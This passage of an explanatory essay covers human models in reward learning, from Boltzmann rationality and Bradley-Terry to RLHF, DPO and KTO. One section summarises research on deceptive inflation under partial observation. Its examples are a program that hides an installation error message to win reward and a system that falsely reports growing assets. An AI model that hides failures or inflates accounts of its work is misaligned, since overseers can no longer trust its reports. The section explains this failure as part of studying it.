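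The coffee cup example shows the effect of β. Suppose the arm considers only two possibilities, initially equally likely, which are that its owner deducts one point per metre above the laptop or two. The direct path scores 0.1 higher than the detour under the first possibility and 0.2 lower under the second. The owner chooses the detour. With β = 10, that choice has a probability of 27% under the lower deduction and 88% under the higher one, so the probability of the higher deduction rises from 50% to 77%. With β = 1, it rises only to 54%. If a designer sets β too high, the robot will draw firm conclusions from what may have been a slip.

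Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrators who were good but not perfect. It recovered the rewards more accurately than an algorithm from 2000 that looked for a single reward function.

Their formula assumes that a person who may slip now will act perfectly afterwards. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a variant in which the person's estimate of the future allows for later mistakes too. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies the exponential rule to whole trajectories instead of single actions. Among the distributions of trajectories whose average features match those of the demonstrations, it finds the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. That distribution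 is exponential in a weighted sum of the features.

### Why an exponential?

The justifications that researchers offer for the formula start from quite different pictures of a person.

In one interpretation, the person perceives each option's reward plus some random noise and picks the option with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. If the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) with a spread proportional to 1/β, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. If the noise follows the ordinary bell curve instead, the result is the older Thurstone-Mosteller model. The two models usually fit data on pairs about equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues note, so the exact shape of the noise matters little for comparisons.

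Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option. They assume only that the person's average reward falls short of the best possible by ε, then find the choice probabilities with the highest entropy given that shortfall. The logarithm of each probability must equal β · r(c) plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula in logarithmic form. A larger ε means a smaller β. For two options whose rewards differ by one point, ε = 0.27 gives β = 1 and ε = 0.12 gives β = 2.

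A third justification treats thinking as costly. An antelope that compared every escape route would be eaten before it finished, as Ortega and Braun (2012) remark in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. Their chooser starts from habits p₀ and picks new probabilities p to maximise

E[ U ] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where E[ U ] is the average benefit and the second term charges for moving away from habit. The solution is p(c) ∝ p₀(c) · exp(β · U(c)), where ∝ means "proportional to". If the habits favour no option, this is the Boltzmann formula. Cundy and Filan read β as the amount of energy a person can spend on finding out which action is best.

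None of these arguments shows that people choose this way. The entropy argument, for instance, supports the model as an assumption to use when a modeller knows only the average quality of a person's choices. Someone who always errs in the same direction can have the same average as someone who errs at random, and real mistakes often follow patterns.

### Options and what they stand for

The formalism that lets Jeon and colleagues apply the formula to so many kinds of feedback has two ingredients besides the reward. The *choice set* C contains the options the person had. The *grounding function* ψ maps each option to robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but cannot score a sentence or a push. The probability of a choice is then

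P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[ r(ξ) ]), with the trajectory ξ drawn from ψ(c)

For a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories on the screen, while for a demonstration it is every trajectory the person could have shown. In both cases, each option stands for itself. Nobody lists the choice set for a demonstration, so the designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward.

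Grounding lets the model treat pressing an off switch as a comparison between two trajectories. When the laptop's owner sees the arm coming, they can press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the arm's trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory the arm had planned. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that the owner presses the switch. An instruction such as "avoid the laptop" stands for all the trajectories that stay clear of it, and the formula uses their average reward. Pushes on the arm need a more elaborate grounding.

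Each type of feedback can also have its own β, so a robot that learns from both careful comparisons and panicked presses of the off switch can weight them differently.

If β is very large, the probabilities turn into a hard constraint that the chosen option must have at least as high a reward as every other. According to Jeon and colleagues, most earlier methods that learned rewards from comparisons used constraints like this, with various penalties for breaking them. Akrour's one-point margin of 2011 is an example. An early exception was a 2016 paper by Rachel Holladay, Dragan and two others, which used the Boltzmann model.

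### The formula in RLHF

The first equation in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to two video clips. A clip's reward is the sum of the learned rewards at each step in it. The equation omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Training adjusts the reward network to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each of the person's answers. If the person calls the clips equally good, the program counts the answer as half a vote for each. It discards pairs the person cannot compare.

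They made one change to the human model. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which makes the formula

P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

At a gap of 5, the plain formula predicts that the person will choose the better clip 99% of the time, and the new one predicts 94%. The new formula's prediction never goes above 95%, however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues explain that people make some errors at a constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious.

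The change protects the reward estimate from careless answers. At a reward gap of 10, the plain formula gives a wrong answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000. If a tired contractor presses the wrong key, training will pull the two rewards strongly together to make that answer more probable. The extra term raises the chance to about 1 in 20, so the same mistake barely moves the rewards.

Ziegler and colleagues took the formula to text in 2019. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations or summaries, so they used Luce's rule for four options:

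P(y_b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / [exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃))]

Under this rule, an answer that scores one point higher than three equally good rivals is chosen 48% of the time. The formula has no β and no term for random choices by the human. InstructGPT later split longer rankings into pairs, which made the calculation Bradley-Terry again.

### Direct preference optimisation

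Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same model of the human to remove the separate reward network. They started from the objective of the last step of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty's weight is written λ here because β is the rationality coefficient.

1. For any reward r, the best policy is π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one. The reason is that the quantity to maximise equals λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it costs nothing when π equals π*.
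2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ · log Z(x). Computing Z(x) is too expensive in practice, since it involves every possible answer.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. Training can therefore adjust the policy directly. For each pair with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, it minimises

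−log σ( λ · log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − λ · log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) )

Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely as it was and the rejected answer half as likely. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the implied reward gap is 0.14 and the predicted chance of the annotator making the choice they did is 53%. Training will keep pushing the two answers apart, hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

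Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF did, and matched or beat it at summarising and at answering single questions. The method needs no reinforcement learning, but it depends on the Bradley-Terry model as much as standard RLHF does.

The policy in the first step has the same form as Ortega and Braun's model of a decision-maker for whom thinking takes effort. The starting model corresponds to the decision-maker's habits, and 1/λ corresponds to its β. So after ideal RLHF training, the language model is itself Boltzmann-rational with respect to the learned reward. The developer sets its coefficient, 1/λ, which is separate from the annotators' β.

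### What language-model training left out

Leaving out β is harmless when there is one annotator who is equally reliable on every question, because β then only sets the units of the reward. Roboticists, including Bobu and colleagues, often leave it out too. Research on inferring preferences from behaviour still uses it, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does.

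Leaving out β matters more when reliability varies, because the formula then gives a hasty answer the same weight as a careful one. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on about 60% of their four-way questions, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired annotators on only 38% of the questions for sentiment and 46% for one of the summarising tasks.

The units also affect the KL penalty. If annotators become noisier and their β halves, the fitted rewards also halve. With λ unchanged, this keeps the trained model as close to its starting point as doubling λ would have. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the reward model's scores to a fixed spread. Direct preference optimisation has no such step, so noise in the annotators' answers directly limits how far the model moves.

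Language-model developers usually keep a single best-fitting reward model instead of a posterior. In the coffee-cup example with β = 10, they would adopt the higher deduction and discard the 23% chance that the lower one was right. Christiano and colleagues kept a rough substitute for the posterior by training a set of reward networks on different samples of the answers and using their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Developers keep a single model largely because a full posterior takes much more computation. Jeon and colleagues say the exact calculation is often infeasible in robotics too, and that researchers there also resort to approximations or a single best fit. Losing the posterior matters most for a system that has to decide whether it has enough information to act.

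The choice set, which for an annotator is the answers on the screen, has received the least attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the model's limitations that an answer gets the same reward whatever the alternatives were. An annotator who has to choose between two false answers can only pick the less bad one. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves every comparison unchanged, so the reward model cannot learn from any number of such choices that both answers were bad. The annotator has no option like the off switch that a robot's user can reach for.

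### Robotics or choice theory?

The formula came from older choice theory, as the credits in the 2017 paper suggest. That paper does not cite Ramachandran and Amir, Ziebart's 2008 paper, or Holladay's work on comparisons. Among roboticists, Bobu and colleagues also trace the formula to econometrics and mathematical psychology. Many other arguments lead to the same formula, and Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty, including one based on the game of conkers.

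Researchers in robotics and inverse reinforcement learning did more to extend the formula's use. They applied it to demonstrations, physical pushes on the robot and decisions to switch it off. They also estimated how reliable the person's choices were and kept track of a range of possible reward functions. RLHF adopted little of this because it began with people explicitly choosing between options on a screen, and the 1952 Bradley-Terry model was enough for that.

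## What happens when the human model is wrong

The noisy-choice model assumes that people's mistakes are random. People also make systematic mistakes, which collecting more data does not remove.

Suppose an annotator compares two answers. The short one is better by half a point, but the annotator overrates long answers by a full point. With β = 1, the annotator picks the long answer 62% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts it half a point ahead. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would only estimate that wrong figure more precisely. An annotator with no length bias who picked at random on a third of the questions would still choose the short answer 58% of the time, so enough data would rank the two answers correctly.

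Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed human model and real behaviour *misspecification*. A likely example from language-model training is that some of Ziegler's annotators seem to have taken copied sentences as a sign of an accurate summary. In her 2023 talk, Dragan called the noisy-choice model "completely wrong", though she added that it can be useful. Her group at Berkeley did much of the research on how much misspecification matters.

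### How much damage a small error can do

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan simulated people with known biases and tried to infer their rewards from their actions. Assuming the Boltzmann model gave far worse results than using the correct model of the bias, both in randomly generated decision problems and in simulated driving. Knowing that a person was myopic, meaning that they gave too much weight to the near future, often helped a great deal, even when the assumed degree of myopia was wrong.

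In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measured error in the human model as the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

The first result concerns the worst case. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations, there is always a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely actions are exactly those demonstrated, but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

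They illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, describes the person's taste, and a high θ means they prefer high numbers. Under the Boltzmann model, a pick of 0.9 suggests that θ is near 1. But if people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9, the same pick is overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0. The interval can be so narrow that even these people hardly ever depart from the model's predictions.

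This construction places the quirk exactly where the data happen to fall, and Hong and colleagues think it unlikely in practice. They rule it out with a condition called *log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. If both the real person and the assumed model meet this condition, then

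E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · KL(π* ‖ π̃)

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, π* is the person's real policy, and π̃ is the assumed one. The left side is the squared error averaged over possible sets of demonstrations, and the divergence on the right is averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

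The bound is more useful for showing the direction of an effect than its size. For myopia, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence in terms of the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, an assumed factor of 0.95 and a real one of 0.90, their bound on the divergence is 100, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

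Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the reward error shrank steadily as the human model improved. They also recorded ten people, including members of their own laboratory, playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate this play, then tested human models that mixed it with a near-perfect policy in varying proportions. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the share of the imitation policy increased. However, the pad's position was the only unknown, and a language model's reward has far more parameters.

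The guarantee does not extend to reward models in RLHF. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability curves downward in the weights, or at least never upward. A neural network does not meet this condition, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the parameters but leaves every score unchanged, so there is no single best set of parameters. Dragan said in her talk that even the part of the condition about the human is probably not quite true.

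### Measuring how noisy people are

The simplest fix is to keep the formula and measure β instead of guessing it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an off switch in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Simulated users first gave feedback based on reward functions the system already knew, so the system could fit β to how often they made mistakes. It then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the users were very noisy, it did much better than a system that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

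Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible at first. One puts option A ahead by a point, and the other puts B ahead by a point. A is better, but the person slips and picks B. The probability of the correct reward function then falls from 50% to 27% if β = 1, and to less than 1% if β = 5. Setting β too low mainly slows learning. If the person never slips but the system assumes β = 0.2, every answer moves the estimate in the right direction, but ten answers raise the probability of the correct reward function only to 88%. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to choose a low value.

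Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. It improved results for simulated users who were myopic or who paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not for those who were too optimistic about their luck. A system with the correct model of the bias often did much better.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid world. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard to give. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This is mildly encouraging for RLHF, which relies on comparisons. But choosing between two paths on a coloured grid is much easier than judging text, which even Ziegler and colleagues often disagreed about.

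Calibration of this kind is also harder for text. A grid-world user can follow a made-up reward function such as "blue squares are worth two points", but a developer who had a comparable formula for good answers wouldn't need annotators. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on getting a person to internalize a known reward function, which won't always be possible.

### Mistakes that repeat

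Imagine a commuter who has three routes to work and takes a slightly longer one four days in a row. The Boltzmann model treats each day as a fresh draw, so it still predicts the shortest route for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use this example to argue that the model leaves out habit. They suggest that people choose a whole policy noisily and then stick to it:

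p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but now each action the person takes helps predict the next. In a simplified version of the example, the commuter either always takes the long route or always takes the short one, and the short one is better by one point. With β = 1, the probability that the commuter takes the long route starts at 27%. It rises to 100% after one trip along that route, whereas under the ordinary Boltzmann model it would stay at 27% every morning.

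There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over them with a neural network that receives a string of random numbers along with the current situation. Each string produces a different policy, and training rewards the network for policies that are good and varied. Watching a person act then narrows down which strings fit that person's behavior.

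They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on a large set of recordings of human play, even though it used less than three minutes of the current player's moves. It also produced better partners for a simulated human cook.

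Laidlaw and Dragan did not try to infer rewards, but they point out that if a model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, there is little hope of using it to infer an unknown one.

RLHF treats each of an annotator's comparisons as a separate draw, just as the Boltzmann model treats a commuter's choices, even when the annotator has made hundreds of comparisons and consistently favoured bulleted lists, or answers that agree with their own opinions. In principle, a developer could learn such habits from an annotator's earlier choices and correct for them, but it is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. Overcooked has a score, so a detour around the kitchen is clearly a mistake. A fondness for lists could be a bad habit, or it could be a preference that the reward model is supposed to learn. Roboticists faced this problem too. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which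 Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on several similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases.

### Prospect theory, from cups to chatbots

Researchers understand some departures from the noisy-choice model well enough to write equations for them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed *prospect theory* to describe how people choose between gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive to changes as the amounts grow, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. With the median parameter values from the original experiments, a gain of R has a subjective value of R^0.88, and a loss of the same size has a value of −2.25 · R^0.88.

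In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon, Biyik and colleagues built this theory into a robot that stacks cups with a person. The person could aim for a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower is worth 21 points on average, so the Boltzmann model gives it a probability of at least 50%, whatever the value of β. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower.

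Diminishing sensitivity alone can explain this. A gain of 20 points has a subjective value of about 14. A gain of 105 has a value of about 60, so a 20% chance of it is worth about 12. Giving extra weight to the 20% chance would have the opposite effect, so the net effect depends on the parameters the researchers fit for each group.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. They chose the stable tower in three-quarters of the trials, and a robot that modelled them as maximising their average score kept reaching for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware model, each person and robot finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. In a separate survey of 30 people about a yellow traffic light, most said they would stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on was better on average. The risk-aware model fitted these answers better too.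 The faster stacking is more convincing evidence, because the survey comparison somewhat favours the risk-aware model, which has more adjustable parameters, and Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to.

Prospect theory has also entered language-model training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation*, which learns from single answers that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable. Like direct preference optimisation, it has no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the average of these values as high as possible:

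- desirable answer: w₊ · σ( k · [r(x, y) − z] )
- undesirable answer: w₋ · σ( k · [z − r(x, y)] )

The reward r(x, y) is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer y to prompt x. The reference point z is an estimate of the model's overall change, measured by KL divergence. The constant k sets how quickly the value levels off, and w₊ and w₋ set how much gains and losses count.

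The method keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity, but uses a different curve because the original made training unstable. It drops the distortion of probabilities, since people never see the full range of answers a model might give. By default it also drops loss aversion, giving desirable and undesirable answers a weight of 1 each. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made undesirable answers count twice as much as desirable ones, close to the human ratio of 2.25, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 52.6% to 30.5% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. For most purposes they recommend giving desirable answers equal or slightly greater total weight, whereas human loss aversion gives more weight to losses.

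Kahneman-Tversky optimisation therefore does not model annotators in the way that Kwon's work models people stacking cups. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not fit the curve to anyone's judgements, but kept the parts of the theory that trained good language models. The method matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and removing the reference point lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on both sets of problems.

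The curve does help with human error in one way, because it is nearly flat at both ends. If somebody has marked a terrible answer as desirable, the example has little influence on training. Christiano's allowance for random answers has a similar effect. But Ethayarajh and colleagues note that their method may also ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn.

*MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes it as an alternative to training on pairs. Robotics researchers had used prospect theory earlier, but they do not seem to have been the source for Ethayarajh and colleagues, who took it directly from Kahneman and Tversky's work on gambles.

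### Judging an outcome or a decision

Christiano's version of the formula also assumes that when people compare two clips of behaviour, they respond to the total reward earned during each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Bradley Knox, who had earlier built TAMER, argues with Hatgis-Kessell and other colleagues that people care more about whether the behaviour was sensible.

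Suppose a delivery van loses one point per step and is six steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Almost anyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues capture this with *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of perfect play:

regret = V*(start) − [ reward during the clip + V*(end) ]

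V* is the total reward that a perfect driver could still earn from a given position. It is −6 at the start, −4 at the end of the first clip and −8 at the end of the second. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

To test this on real people, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with 50 points for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The instructions gave the points as dollars, so the researchers knew what reward the workers had in mind. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers. They scored each model by its average prediction error, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62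 and the regret model scored 0.57. These scores correspond to giving the workers' actual answers a probability of roughly 54% and 57%, so the regret model was better but still far from complete.

The choice between the regret and summed-reward models mattered most when data were scarce. With about 90 preferences or fewer, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often. With about 180 or more, both always led to it. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the model led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

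*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why the wrong model works at all. The team, which now included Dragan, worked out what a system learns if people judge by regret but its model of them uses summed reward. It learns the *optimal advantage*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), instead of a reward function. This is like the advantage in COACH, but measured against perfect behaviour instead of the learner's current behaviour.

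The mistake is fairly harmless in principle. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. A system that treats advantages as rewards can earn a total of at most zero, which it gets by always taking the best action. It also learns faster, because each advantage already reflects future rewards.

In practice, the learned scores contain errors. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot show whether every step's score is too high by the same amount. If the scores around some loop add up to more than zero, a system that maximises the total score will circle forever and never finish the task. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing maximising the total score with picking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in 75 simulations, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total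 correctly predicted which method would do better.

Interpreting the reward model's score as an advantage also resolves an oddity in chatbot training. RLHF usually treats each reply in a conversation as if nothing came after it. If the score is an ordinary reward, this is short-sighted, because a good clarifying question gets little reward by itself and its benefit comes only in the next reply. If the score is an advantage, an annotator who preferred the clarifying question has already counted that later benefit, so the best policy is to give the highest-scoring reply each time. The code is the same under both interpretations, so this part of the research gives developers a new explanation of what they already do without requiring them to change it. The difference would matter to a developer who wanted to add up scores over a long conversation, because that could count the same benefit twice.

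These experiments do not show that annotators judge text by regret. The human data come from the delivery game, and the 2023 study used simulated preferences. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is hard to do when checking a long legal answer.

### What the annotator cannot see

All the models so far assume that people know what the system did. The laptop's owner can watch the robot arm's whole path, but an annotator may see only a language model's final report of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically models evaluators who see only part of what happened, and proves that training on their feedback can produce specific failures, including *deceptive inflation*, in which the system makes its work look better than it is. The paper's example is a system that manages someone's money and tells them their assets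 are growing when they are not.

Human feedback can reward a program for hiding its failures even when the annotator reasons correctly. Suppose a program has to install some software, and success is worth one point and failure nothing. The annotator sees only the program's report. An error message in the report proves that the installation failed, so the annotator values that run at 0. A clean report usually means success, say 90% of the time, so the annotator values it at 0.9. When an installation fails, the program therefore gains 0.9 points by hiding the error message. To correct for this, the human model has to include what the annotator could see. A better estimate of the annotator's rationality (β) or a model of human biases wouldn't help, because the annotator made no mistake in reasoning.

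*When Your AIs Deceive You* mentions an early warning from robotics, a 2017 case in which evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand. It also cites two studies from 2024 that found deceptive behaviour emerging when evaluators had partial information or limited time. Of the departures from the noisy-choice model discussed here, this one is the most directly connected to language models, because the theory was written for RLHF.

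### When a crude model is good enough

Language-model developers have left out most of these refinements and still trained very capable systems. One reason may be that more data can make up for a less accurate human model. In the delivery game, even the worse model led to near-perfect driving with enough comparisons.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found stronger evidence in language models. Instead of learning a reward model, they gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer a reward of −1, then trained with a simplified version of proximal policy optimisation. GPT-4 judged this to do as well as direct preference optimisation on six of seven models. It did clearly worse on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, and it was sensitive to its settings. They conclude that preference data may not be necessary if the training formula has the right shape. The fixed rewards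 assume that preferred answers are good and rejected answers are bad, which they call naive. This assumption fails when an annotator has to choose between two false answers.

There is also a more general argument that the exact formula does not matter. If people are more likely to pick the better of two answers than the worse one, the better answer will win most of the time over enough comparisons. A reward model can then learn the correct order without knowing how the chance of a mistake depends on how much better one answer is. The order is enough for a developer who just wants to pick the best of ten drafts.

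This argument depends on people being right more often than wrong on each kind of question. The annotator who is biased towards long answers does not meet this condition, and neither does the annotator who never sees the error message. The cup-stackers also fail to meet it if the aim is to maximise the average score. In each case, more data would make a reward model more confident in the wrong ranking.

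The order of outcomes is also not enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises an average. An example from Knox and colleagues applies equally well to whether a language model should guess. Suppose admitting ignorance is worth 0, a wrong guess is worth −10, and a guess has an even chance of being right. If a right guess is worth 11, guessing gains half a point on average, and if it is worth 9, guessing loses half a point. The outcomes have the same order in both cases, so the order alone does not determine whether to guess.

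Comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better, but only under an assumption about how people make mistakes. If people prefer one answer 88% of the time, the plain Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 puts the reward gap between the answers at about 2 points. Christiano's version, which assumes 10% of choices are random, puts it at about 2.5. A crude human model is therefore much safer for ranking finished answers, which requires only knowing which is better, than for training a policy that has to weigh risks.

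Developers can sometimes correct a known bias without modelling the whole person. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a language model to judge other models' answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report some of their results on a version that adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers. *Human irrationality* gives some reason to expect such partial corrections to help, since in its simulations the type of bias often mattered more than its exact strength. But someone still has to notice the bias first. Dragan said in 2023 that she had worked on human models for a long time with little progress, and that she hoped large models' understanding of human behaviour would help to build better ones.

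## Comparing two behaviours, from robot clips to chatbot answers

Researchers and developers ask people which of two behaviours is better. That question hardly changed between the robot experiments and chatbots, but people went from comparing a second or two of movement to comparing complete pieces of writing.

### Why not scores or demonstrations?

Roboticists turned to comparisons largely because people had trouble demonstrating the tasks. Christiano and colleagues shared that reason, and they avoided numerical scores because they found people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them, especially clips of simulated robots. For example, someone watching a one-legged robot can see which of two hops went further without knowing whether to score the longer one 6 or 8.

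The argument about demonstrations is weaker for text, because most adults can write a passable summary. But imitation has other drawbacks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that a model trained to imitate people learns from their bad summaries as well as their good ones, and that this training treats a made-up fact no differently from a slightly odd choice of word. Comparisons let annotators show which mistakes matter. In their tests, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on comparisons beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, while a model ten times as large trained only to imitate people did so 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time.

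Before settling on comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to rate each text from 1 to 10. Careful annotators often used the scale differently from one another. Many ratings also bunched around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The worst problem was that ratings drifted during training as annotators got used to the model's new output, much as scores had shifted among the people who trained the virtual dog.

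Scores can still work for learning a reward. Stiennon and colleagues describe a 2019 project in which Böhm and others learned one for news summaries from ratings of only 2,500 summaries.

Chaudhari and colleagues also argue that comparisons yield more data, since rating nine answers gives nine data points and ranking them gives 36 pairs, but this overstates the gain because many of the pairs follow from others. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, so a ranking holds at most as much information as 18.5 independent yes-or-no judgements. The overlap between pairs also caused a practical problem in training InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by training on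 all the pairs from one prompt together, which was also faster because the network had to process each answer only once.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested how well a system could learn a task without seeing its reward. They chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the system, and used it only to measure the result. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also kept episodes running after a robot fell over or a player died, because ending them would have revealed something about the goal.

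Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For Hopper, the one-legged robot, this meant the clip in which its centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. A typical comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In parallel runs, a program that had access to the true reward made the comparisons instead, always choosing the clip with the higher total reward.

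The eight simulated robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole to making a four-legged "ant" run. With 700 comparisons, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the system did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. On the ant task, the system did clearly better with human answers than with the program's, apparently because the contractors' instructions put standing upright first.

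The results from human labels are less reliable than those from the program's labels. Each human result comes from a single run, while each of the program's results is an average of five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the human labels for two of the eight tasks.

Results on the seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 answers from the program, the system matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, although it improved a lot at both. Human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, and often produced results similar to those from 40% fewer program labels. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game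 are confusing.

On Enduro, a racing game, the system trained on the contractors' answers beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's own score. An untrained system drives at random and seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns the points that would teach it to overtake. The contractors gave credit for getting closer to the car in front.

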